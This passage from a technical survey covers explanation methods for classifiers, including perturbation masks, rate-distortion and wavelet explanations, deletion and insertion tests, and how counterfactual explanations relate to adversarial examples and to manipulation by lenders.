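- The L1 cost on the deleted area prevents the search from simply blurring the whole image.
- A smoothness cost, the sum of |∇m|³ over the mask, discourages thin, intricate patterns.
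- The search optimises a mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarges it eightfold, so it can't draw fine detail.
- Random shifts of up to three pixels prevent the mask from relying on exact alignment with the image.

The smoothness penalty also blurs the boundary between kept and deleted pixels. A mask that drops from 1 to 0 in one step has a penalty of 1, while one that drops in four equal steps has a penalty of 4 × (¼)³ = 1/16. Because soft edges are penalized much less, the mask no longer gives a clean list of features.

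Fong and Vedaldi checked for artefacts by turning masks learned with blur into simple on-off shapes and using them to perturb 5,000 images with blur, noise and a constant. All three lowered the scores quickly, which would be unlikely if the masks worked only because of some peculiarity of blurring. One mask also showed that, for a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", deleting the spoon lowered the score more than deleting the jar of sauce. Judging by some of the training images they examined, spoons seemed to be more common than jars in that class.

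### Why the later method fixed the area

The weights on area and smoothness have no natural values. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the score, the area and the smoothness are "not commensurate", so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. Their method fixes the share of the image to keep and looks for the mask of that size with the highest class score. It considers only sufficiently smooth masks, so it needs no smoothness weight. It then repeats the search for several areas and reports the smallest area whose mask reaches a chosen score, normally the original image's score.

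The method sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. For example, the mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3) has the right sum for keeping two of four pixels. Sorted, it is (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9), and its squared distance from (0, 0, 1, 1) is 0.30. Reducing this distance to zero fixes the area and makes the mask binary. Fixing only the sum Σmᵤ would not make the mask binary, because a uniformly half-transparent mask has the same sum as one that keeps half the pixels. The objective includes the distance as a penalty, with a weight so large that the weight's exact value hardly matters.

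Fixed areas also make masks of different sizes comparable. On 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the kept area grew towards the smallest sufficient one. The claim by Fong and colleagues that no smaller mask can score as high holds only within their family of smooth masks, and only if gradient descent found the best mask at each size. They tested six areas, from 5% to 80%, so a reported 20% means only that 20% was enough and 10% was not.

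### Rate-distortion explanations

Filling the deleted area with a single blur or constant tests only one way of losing information. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, fill it with random values and average over them. For a set S of kept features, the distortion is

D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

where Φ is the class score and y equals x on S and is random elsewhere. The explanation is the smallest S with a distortion of at most a chosen ε. The name comes from data compression, where the rate is the size of the compressed file and the distortion is the error after decompression. If Φ only outputs 0 or 1, requiring the label to survive 95% of random fillings is the same as requiring a distortion of at most 0.025.

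Finding S is very hard in the worst case. With yes-or-no features, deciding whether k features are enough is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP. The search has to choose a set and also estimate a probability over all the ways of filling in the other features. Macdonald and colleagues show that approximation is hard too. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, for any α between 0 and 1, while simply selecting all d features guarantees a factor of d.

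They therefore relax the problem in the usual way. Each feature gets a score s between 0 and 1, its value becomes a mixture s · x + (1 − s) · noise, and the search minimises D(s) + λ‖s‖₁. A linear model shows what the relaxation does. Suppose the random values are independent and average the original ones, with standard deviation σᵢ, and the model's weights are wᵢ. The distortion is then ½Σ(1 − sᵢ)²wᵢ²σᵢ², and setting the slope to zero gives

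sᵢ = max(0, 1 − λ/(wᵢ²σᵢ²)).

If wᵢ²σᵢ² is 4, 1 and 0.25 for three features and λ = 1, their scores are 0.75, 0 and 0. The L1 penalty sets the scores of the unimportant features to exactly 0, but it also shrinks the score of the important one, keeping it below 1.

As with attacks, a limit on the L1 norm can replace the penalty. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) minimises the distortion subject to ‖s‖₁ ≤ k, so the user controls the size of the explanation directly by choosing k.

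### Sparse in one representation, dense in another

All these methods select pixels, but an image has other descriptions. Wavelets describe it by its overall brightness and by differences between neighbouring regions, from coarse to fine. For a row of four pixels, the simplest wavelets, called Haar wavelets, give the coefficients

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2, h₂ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2,
h₃ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, h₄ = (x₃ − x₄)/√2.

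| Signal | Pixels | Coefficients | Non-zero pixels | Non-zero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| One edge | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| One bright pixel | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.71, 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each signal has the same L2 norm in pixels and in wavelets, but going from pixels to wavelets lowers the edge's L1 norm from 2 to 1.6 and raises the bright pixel's from 1 to 1.71. An L1 penalty is therefore smaller for the bright pixel when computed on pixels, and smaller for the edge when computed on wavelet coefficients. If a model's score is the difference between the left and right halves, it depends on all four pixels but on only one wavelet coefficient, h₂. Raising h₂ by 0.1 changes every pixel by 0.05, so the sparsest possible change in wavelets can be completely dense in pixels.

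*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in CartoonX. Photographs consist largely of smooth areas separated by edges, so they need few wavelet coefficients. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) contrasts the resulting cartoon-like explanations with the rough, jittery ones that pixel masks produce.

CartoonX puts a mask on the wavelet coefficients and applies the L1 penalty to the mask rather than the coefficients, so keeping a large coefficient adds no more to the penalty than keeping a small one. The mask starts at 1 everywhere. At each of 2,000 steps, CartoonX draws 64 samples of random noise, replaces the masked-out part of the coefficients with each sample, converts the results back to images and measures how much the network's output changes. It then updates the mask with Adam and clips it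 to the range 0 to 1. The noise has the same mean and spread as the image's coefficients at each scale.

CartoonX's final explanation is a simplified grey image that should keep the network's decision unchanged, not a map of important pixels. In a photograph labelled "sports car", it blurred out the dogs and another vehicle, which suggests that their details were irrelevant to the label. In another, the network had labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and the simplified image looked like a man holding a baby. That resemblance may explain the error, but this is a person's interpretation of a blurred image.

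On 100 ImageNet images, CartoonX preserved the output better than pixel-based methods when each kept the same small share of its coefficients. Kolek and colleagues report that keeping random wavelet coefficients was no better than keeping random pixels, which suggests that the efficiency of wavelets alone doesn't explain the advantage. CartoonX took about 45 seconds per image, compared with half a second for a standard gradient-based method.

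A CartoonX explanation can keep irrelevant blurred areas, because one coarse coefficient can cover a large area. In the flat signal above, keeping h₁ uses one unit of mask but makes all four pixels nonzero. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second L1 penalty, on the pixel values of the explanation, so keeping h₁ also adds 2 to the pixel norm. Its method, ShearletX, also replaces wavelets with shearlets, which describe slanted and curved edges with fewer coefficients.

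The ShearletX paper scores an explanation by dividing the share of the class probability it retains by the share of image information it retains. Keeping 90% of the probability with 10% of the information gives a score of 9. A separate hallucination score counts edges in the explanation that were not in the original image. On 500 images, ShearletX beat the smooth pixel masks of Fong and colleagues on the first score and created few false edges. Pixel masks with no smoothness constraint did well on one version of the first score but created many false edges, including the outline of an artificial barn. Two versions of the first score measure information by an L1 norm, which ShearletX penalises, so part of its advantage comes from how the score is defined.

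### Deletion and insertion tests

The most common scores for explanations need a ranking of features. *RISE* (2018) introduced the versions now in general use, the deletion and insertion tests. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability as they are removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty or blurred image in the same order, and a larger area is better.

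The two tests correspond to different questions from the start of this section. In the cat example, suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.9 if the picture shows ears or whiskers and 0.1 otherwise, and the picture also contains grass and sky.

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Ears, whiskers, grass, sky | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Ears, grass, sky, whiskers | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An explanation that includes only the ears correctly gives a sufficient set of features and scores as well as any other on insertion, but it can score badly on deletion. If the model needed both ears and whiskers, the rankings would both score 0.20 on deletion, but 0.60 and 0.20 on insertion.

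According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours sharply focused maps, while the insertion test favours more spread-out ones that include secondary evidence. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) likewise found that insertion ranked methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broader maps, so it doesn't use insertion as the sole criterion for ranking methods.

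A more basic objection is that a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in probability may be due to the lost information or to the unfamiliar image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the replacement value, and calls the two tests unreliable in their current state.

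Researchers have responded in several ways. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it. This helps only in the first part of the curve, since deletion also ends far from the real image, at an empty one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two replacements and measures how much the choice affects the scores. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but all the replacements can still produce images unlike those the network was trained on.

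A generative model could fill the gaps with realistic content instead. Kolek and colleagues rejected this for both CartoonX and ShearletX because the generator may restore what the mask removed. If it always adds a car next to a traffic light, a deleted car is put back, and the car wrongly appears irrelevant. Another option is to retrain the classifier on images with missing pixels. Such images then resemble its training data, but the test is run on a different classifier from the one that made the original decision.

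For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes or adds 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class flips, instead of how much its probability moves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also reports the size of the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. For methods that select a set of features, this size is a more suitable measure than a curve, because a binary mask doesn't rank the features within the set.

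Optimising an explanation for a test makes its score on that test weaker evidence. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the difference between the insertion and deletion areas, so a high value shows mainly that the optimiser worked. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve and then examines the network's hidden layers for what it calls pathway rerouting, in which the selected pixels produce the right output through a different internal computation. A high insertion score shows that those pixels are enough to produce the label when the other pixels are replaced in one particular way, but the network may have used other evidence when given the whole image.

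## When a sparse change explains a decision and when it only fools the model

Raising an applicant's recorded income by $25,000 can turn a loan refusal into an approval, and recolouring one pixel can change a network's label for an image from "cat" to "dog". The same algorithm can find both changes, since each is the smallest change that alters the model's output. Most people would call the first an explanation and the second an attack, but researchers disagree about what separates them.

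### Two definitions

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) defines a counterfactual as the closest input to x0 that the model labels differently, whether the new label is right or wrong. It defines an adversarial example as any input within a distance ε of x0 that the model labels differently and wrongly, even if it isn't the closest such input.

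To show that correctness matters, he imagines a classifier that never makes a mistake. A search near a picture of a 3 would still find a counterfactual, such as a similar-looking 9 that the classifier correctly labels 9. This classifier has no adversarial examples, so "counterfactual" and "adversarial example" can't mean the same thing.

Closeness matters because people tend to read every listed change as a cause. Suppose a search returns an input with a higher income and a different gender, although the model ignores gender. The applicant would wrongly conclude that gender played a part. The label-flipping change with the smallest L1 norm can't include gender, because restoring the original gender would keep the new label and reduce the norm.

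The algorithms themselves differ less than the definitions. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear score with weights w that has to change by m. With a squared L2 distance, the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues gives

δ = m · w/(λ + ‖w‖₂²),

while the DeepFool attack gives m · w/‖w‖₂². The two agree as λ approaches zero. (The paper reports exact agreement at a particular positive λ, but the formula falls short of the target score for every positive λ.) In the earlier example with weights 3, 1 and 0.5, both methods then change all three features. With an L1 distance, an attack and a counterfactual search would both change only the first.

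Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues also ran attacks and counterfactual searches on income, bail and credit data, all with L2 distances. When both methods followed the model's gradient, or both searched with a generative model, their rankings of features by how much each changed had average correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. These correlations don't depend on the correct label, so they show that the algorithms find similar inputs, but not that the model misclassifies those inputs.

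### Where the difference might lie

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". But they argued that it differs from a counterfactual explanation because attacks typically spread small changes over many features, and because the altered images don't come from the space of real images.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. They cite an attack that changes one visible pixel and can make a network misclassify most images. They also note that some adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed, so such images can occur in the real world. In their view, the two kinds of change are formally equivalent, and they differ in what the features mean to people. A loan applicant understands what income is, but the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand the label "building".

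Freiesleben doubts that meaning can define the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, because attackers also target tabular data, for example by altering features that experts consider irrelevant, and some researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images. He also objects to defining the difference by purpose, on the grounds that attackers try to hide a change and explainers try to point it out. He argues that a definition shouldn't depend on anyone's intentions, because an applicant could use a counterfactual to deceive a bank.

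The table applies each proposed difference to the two opening cases.

| Proposed difference | One altered pixel | $25,000 more income |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Still a cat, so the new label is wrong | Wrong only if she still wouldn't repay |
| Plausibility | A faulty camera sensor could cause it | Plausible if it fits the rest of her record |
| Purpose | Attack or debugging | Advice or fraud |
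| Meaning of the feature | None on its own | Clear to the applicant |

A change that explains a decision and one that only fools the model can both be plausible, and either can serve an honest or a dishonest purpose, so neither plausibility nor purpose distinguishes them. The correct label identifies errors, but finding it requires information that the model may not have. For example, the model receives the same number whether the applicant earns $25,000 more or only claims to.

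A change can also fool a model and explain its decision at the same time. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by listing two more pets than she has. If the original refusal was correct, the approval is a mistake, because nothing about her has changed. But the change shows that the decision depends on pets, which gives her or the bank's engineers grounds to object. The altered pixel only fools the model, because the picture still shows a cat and the pixel means nothing to a reader. It is true that altering the pixel would have changed the output, but this doesn't explain why the network chose "cat".

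Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance would prevent such cases, but is sceptical because many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so they would be close under any sensible distance. Pixel norms are nonetheless a poor guide to what people see. Duhme and colleagues, for example, mention spatial distortions that can look realistic despite a large pixel distance.

### Do people need few changes?

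Advocates of sparse explanations argue that people can take in only a few items, that a short list of changes is easier to understand and act on, and that the list contains the features the model relies on.

Freiesleben supports the claim about people by pointing to their limited time and cognitive resources. Browne and Swift cite Tim Miller's survey of social science research, which concludes that people rarely give the complete cause of an event and instead select part of it. This supports selective explanations but doesn't establish how many features they should include. Freiesleben also summarises psychological findings about which facts, but not how many, people change when they come up with their own counterfactuals. People prefer to change things that are controllable, recent, exceptional and not too improbable, and to imagine better outcomes.

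A direct test would give people explanations of the same decisions with one, three or ten changes, and measure how well they could then predict the model's decisions or follow the advice. Neither Freiesleben nor Browne and Swift report such a test. The user study by Boreiko and colleagues comes closest. Its raters preferred the less sparse images, but they were machine-learning researchers looking at pixels, so the result is weak evidence about a loan applicant reading a list.

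The single-pixel attack shows that a short list of changes is not always easier to understand. Short lists can also give useless advice, as Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) found in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. One borrower in their data had made three payments 30–59 days late, none 60–89 days late and four more than 90 days late. A method for linear models recommended changing just two features, lowering the number of payments 30–59 days late from three to two and raising the number 60–89 days late from zero to two.

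A recommendation to make more payments two months late is bad advice for a borrower, but it may accurately describe a faulty model. For a linear model, a minimum-cost method raises a count only if a higher count moves the model's score towards approval. The three late-payment counts tend to rise together, and training on correlated features can easily give one of them a weight with the wrong sign. The recommendation would then be more useful to the lender's engineers than to the borrower.

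### Are the listed features the ones the model uses?

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a counterfactual whose changes differ greatly in importance. A model outputs 1 if feature 1 is present along with either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4. It ignores feature 5. The original input has all five features, and the counterfactual removes them all, which changes the output to 0.

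Counting changes would give the five features equal credit. Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over every order in which the features could change, give them 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0. Albini and colleagues note that a search might include a feature like the fifth only to make the counterfactual more plausible. In their example, restoring feature 1 would not undo the counterfactual, because the output stays at 0 while features 2, 3 and 4 are missing. They nevertheless call feature 1 necessary, meaning that restoring it would undo the counterfactual.

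The sparsest counterfactual deletes only feature 1. In any counterfactual with the smallest possible L1 norm, or the fewest possible changed features, restoring any one of the changed features must bring back the original label, because otherwise the restored version would be a smaller counterfactual. So if the search found the true minimum, every changed feature matters to the output. But the counterfactual can leave out other features that the model uses. Here it leaves out features 2, 3 and 4, although deleting features 2 and 3 together would also change the output.

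### Equivalent reasons

Correlated features often give a decision several equivalent explanations. An L1 search tends to pick just one, and retraining can change which one it picks, as with the earlier near-tie. An applicant can lose a loan as a result. Suppose a lender's model uses income and monthly bank deposits, which nearly always rise and fall together. With both features measured in MADs, their weights are 0.80 and 0.79, and an applicant's score has to rise by 0.5. The smallest L1 change raises income by 0.625 MADs and leaves deposits unchanged.

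After retraining, the weights are 0.79 for income and 0.80 for deposits. Anyone with equal values for the two features gets the same score as before, but the explanation is now to raise deposits by 0.625 and leave income unchanged. An applicant who had followed the earlier advice to raise income by 0.625 would still be refused, because that now adds only 0.494 to the score instead of the required 0.5. Raising both features by 0.315 would have been enough under either model. This adds less than 1% to the L1 norm but changes two features instead of one.

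A small difference in the input can also change which feature the explanation involves. Suppose a model approves applicants when the higher of their scores from two credit agencies is at least 700. For an applicant with scores of 650 and 651, the smallest change that leads to approval is raising the second score by 49. If the first score had been 652, the smallest change would have been raising that score by 48.

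### Several equally accurate models

Lenders can often choose among many models with almost the same accuracy, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci tested whether counterfactuals for one model also work on others. They used two credit datasets, with linear models and random forests whose error rates were within 0.05 of the original model's.

They compared two methods that keep changes small with one that searches for counterfactuals resembling real data. They call the first two "sparse", meaning that the L1 or L2 distance is small, not that few features change. For the borrower with late payments, the L2 method changed all eight adjustable features slightly, lowering the number of property loans from 0 to −0.13. The data-based method removed all the late payments and made small changes to three other features, including income.

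The data-based counterfactuals remained valid more often under almost every alternative model, although on one dataset they did slightly worse when moving from random forests to linear models. They also required larger changes, measured both by the total shift in population percentiles and by the largest shift in any one feature. Realism may have made them more robust, but so may moving farther past the decision boundary, just as a larger κ helped attacks transfer to a distilled network.

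Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci also derive an upper bound on the average change needed to get a favorable decision from two models at once. The bound grows with the average gap between the models' scores for people whom at least one model rejects. Two models with the same overall accuracy can score this group very differently, so similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that advice based on one will work for the other. Freiesleben points out that advice can also become outdated, since by the time an applicant has raised her salary, she may be five years older and the bank may be using a different algorithm.

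### Models built to mislead

A lender could also train a model to produce misleading explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) consider an auditor who compares the average change men and women would need to get a loan. The lender wants these averages to look equal while giving men a hidden advantage. Adding a small fixed perturbation to a man's record makes the same counterfactual search find a much smaller change that would get him the loan. In one example, the perturbation changes his age by half a year.

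The method exploits local minima. From the original record, the search descends to a distant counterfactual, but from the perturbed record it descends to a nearby one. Training has two stages:

- The lender first chooses the perturbation and the model's weights together, so that the model is accurate and approves the perturbed records.
- With the perturbation fixed, the lender then adjusts the weights to equalise the costs that the auditor will see, while keeping the cost low for perturbed records.

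The second stage requires knowing how each counterfactual moves as the weights change. Slack and colleagues calculate this from the condition that the search objective has zero gradient at the counterfactual, so the lender doesn't need to know how the auditor's search works internally. With an L1 distance, that condition applies only to the features that change.

On data about loans and violent crime, the hidden counterfactuals required one-half to one-twentieth as much change as those found from the original records, with no loss of accuracy. The manipulation worked on four search methods, including Wachter and colleagues' method and a sparser variant. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) gives the same warning about methods that score each feature's contribution to a decision.

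Slack and colleagues measure the distance to both counterfactuals from the original record. If the first search had found the closest counterfactual, no second search could have found a closer one. The manipulation therefore depends on a search that stops at a local minimum, and an exact solver would defeat it. For models without a practical exact solver, they report that it helps to add noise to the starting point, let the search change fewer features or use a simpler model. But limiting the features may exclude the change that an applicant could most easily make.

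### Does robust training help?

Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks appears to make some explanations sparser. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, study feature attributions, which give each feature a score for its contribution to the output. For a linear classifier with labels y of +1 and −1, each training step changes the weight wᵢ in proportion to

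yxᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ).

After centring, the average of yxᵢ measures how strongly feature i is associated with the label. With ε = 0.1, a feature with an association of 0.3 can keep a positive weight, but one with an association of 0.05 tends to lose it. The resulting sparse weights give sparse attributions. The exact result also depends on the loss, which affects the size of each step.

Chalasani and colleagues observed the same effect in deep networks trained on digits and clothing images, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. An ordinary L1 penalty on the weights worked almost as well for logistic regression but much less well for deep networks. They also proved that training one-layer networks with a suitable penalty on unstable attributions is equivalent to adversarial training.

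*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers an explanation for two-layer networks. As the network becomes infinitely wide and ε approaches zero, L-infinity training selects, from the most accurate classifiers possible, one that balances low complexity against a small average L1 norm of the input gradient. The resulting gradient maps approach a sparse map, whereas ordinary training (ε = 0) gives a noisy one. In the paper's experiments, adversarial training consistently reduced the gradients' average L1 norm.

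A gradient with a smaller L1 norm isn't necessarily sparser, since halving every entry also halves the norm. Sparse attributions also don't determine which of two correlated features a counterfactual should change. In the lender's example, L-infinity training penalises the weights (0.80, 0.79) as much as (1.59, 0), because both pairs sum to 1.59.

Robust training helps more clearly with images. The search produces changes that are meaningful to people only if the network is robust, as with the visual counterfactuals for p = 1.5.

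### What the remedies cost

Requiring counterfactuals to resemble real data rules out some useless advice but usually makes the change larger and less sparse. Albini and colleagues call this a trade-off between explanations that are "true to the model" and ones that are "true to the data".

Requiring a counterfactual to be realistic can make the change much larger. Suppose the lender's weights are 1 for income and −0.9 for deposits, and the score again has to rise by 0.5. Raising income alone by 0.5 is enough. If income and deposits are always equal in real records, both have to rise by 5, so the L1 norm is twenty times larger. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci state that, with a perfect generative model, a realistic counterfactual requires at most twice as much change as the closest one. This bound can't hold for every model. It holds if the realistic input nearest to the closest counterfactual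 also gets the desired label, but in this example that input doesn't.

In the earlier example of income and time in the job, the change to income alone suits an applicant checking her record for mistakes, and the larger change suits one who plans to earn more.

Showing several counterfactuals avoids picking one reason arbitrarily. The lender with weights of 0.80 and 0.79 could tell the applicant that either more income or more deposits would be enough. Each option is sparse, but the applicant has more to read. In the five-feature example, the output changes after deleting feature 1 alone, features 2 and 3 together, or features 2 and 4 together. Listing all three options means listing five deletions instead of one. A reader who ranked features by how often they appear would put feature 2 first, even though deleting feature 1 is enough. Freiesleben considers how many such explanations to show,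 and which ones, an open question.

For images, Browne and Swift suggest describing changes in terms of a network's hidden units instead of its pixels. In their hypothetical example, a picture would have been labeled "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. Changing one such unit could correspond to changing thousands of pixels, so the explanation would be sparse only in the hidden units. The units would also need clear meanings, but Browne and Swift cite one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.
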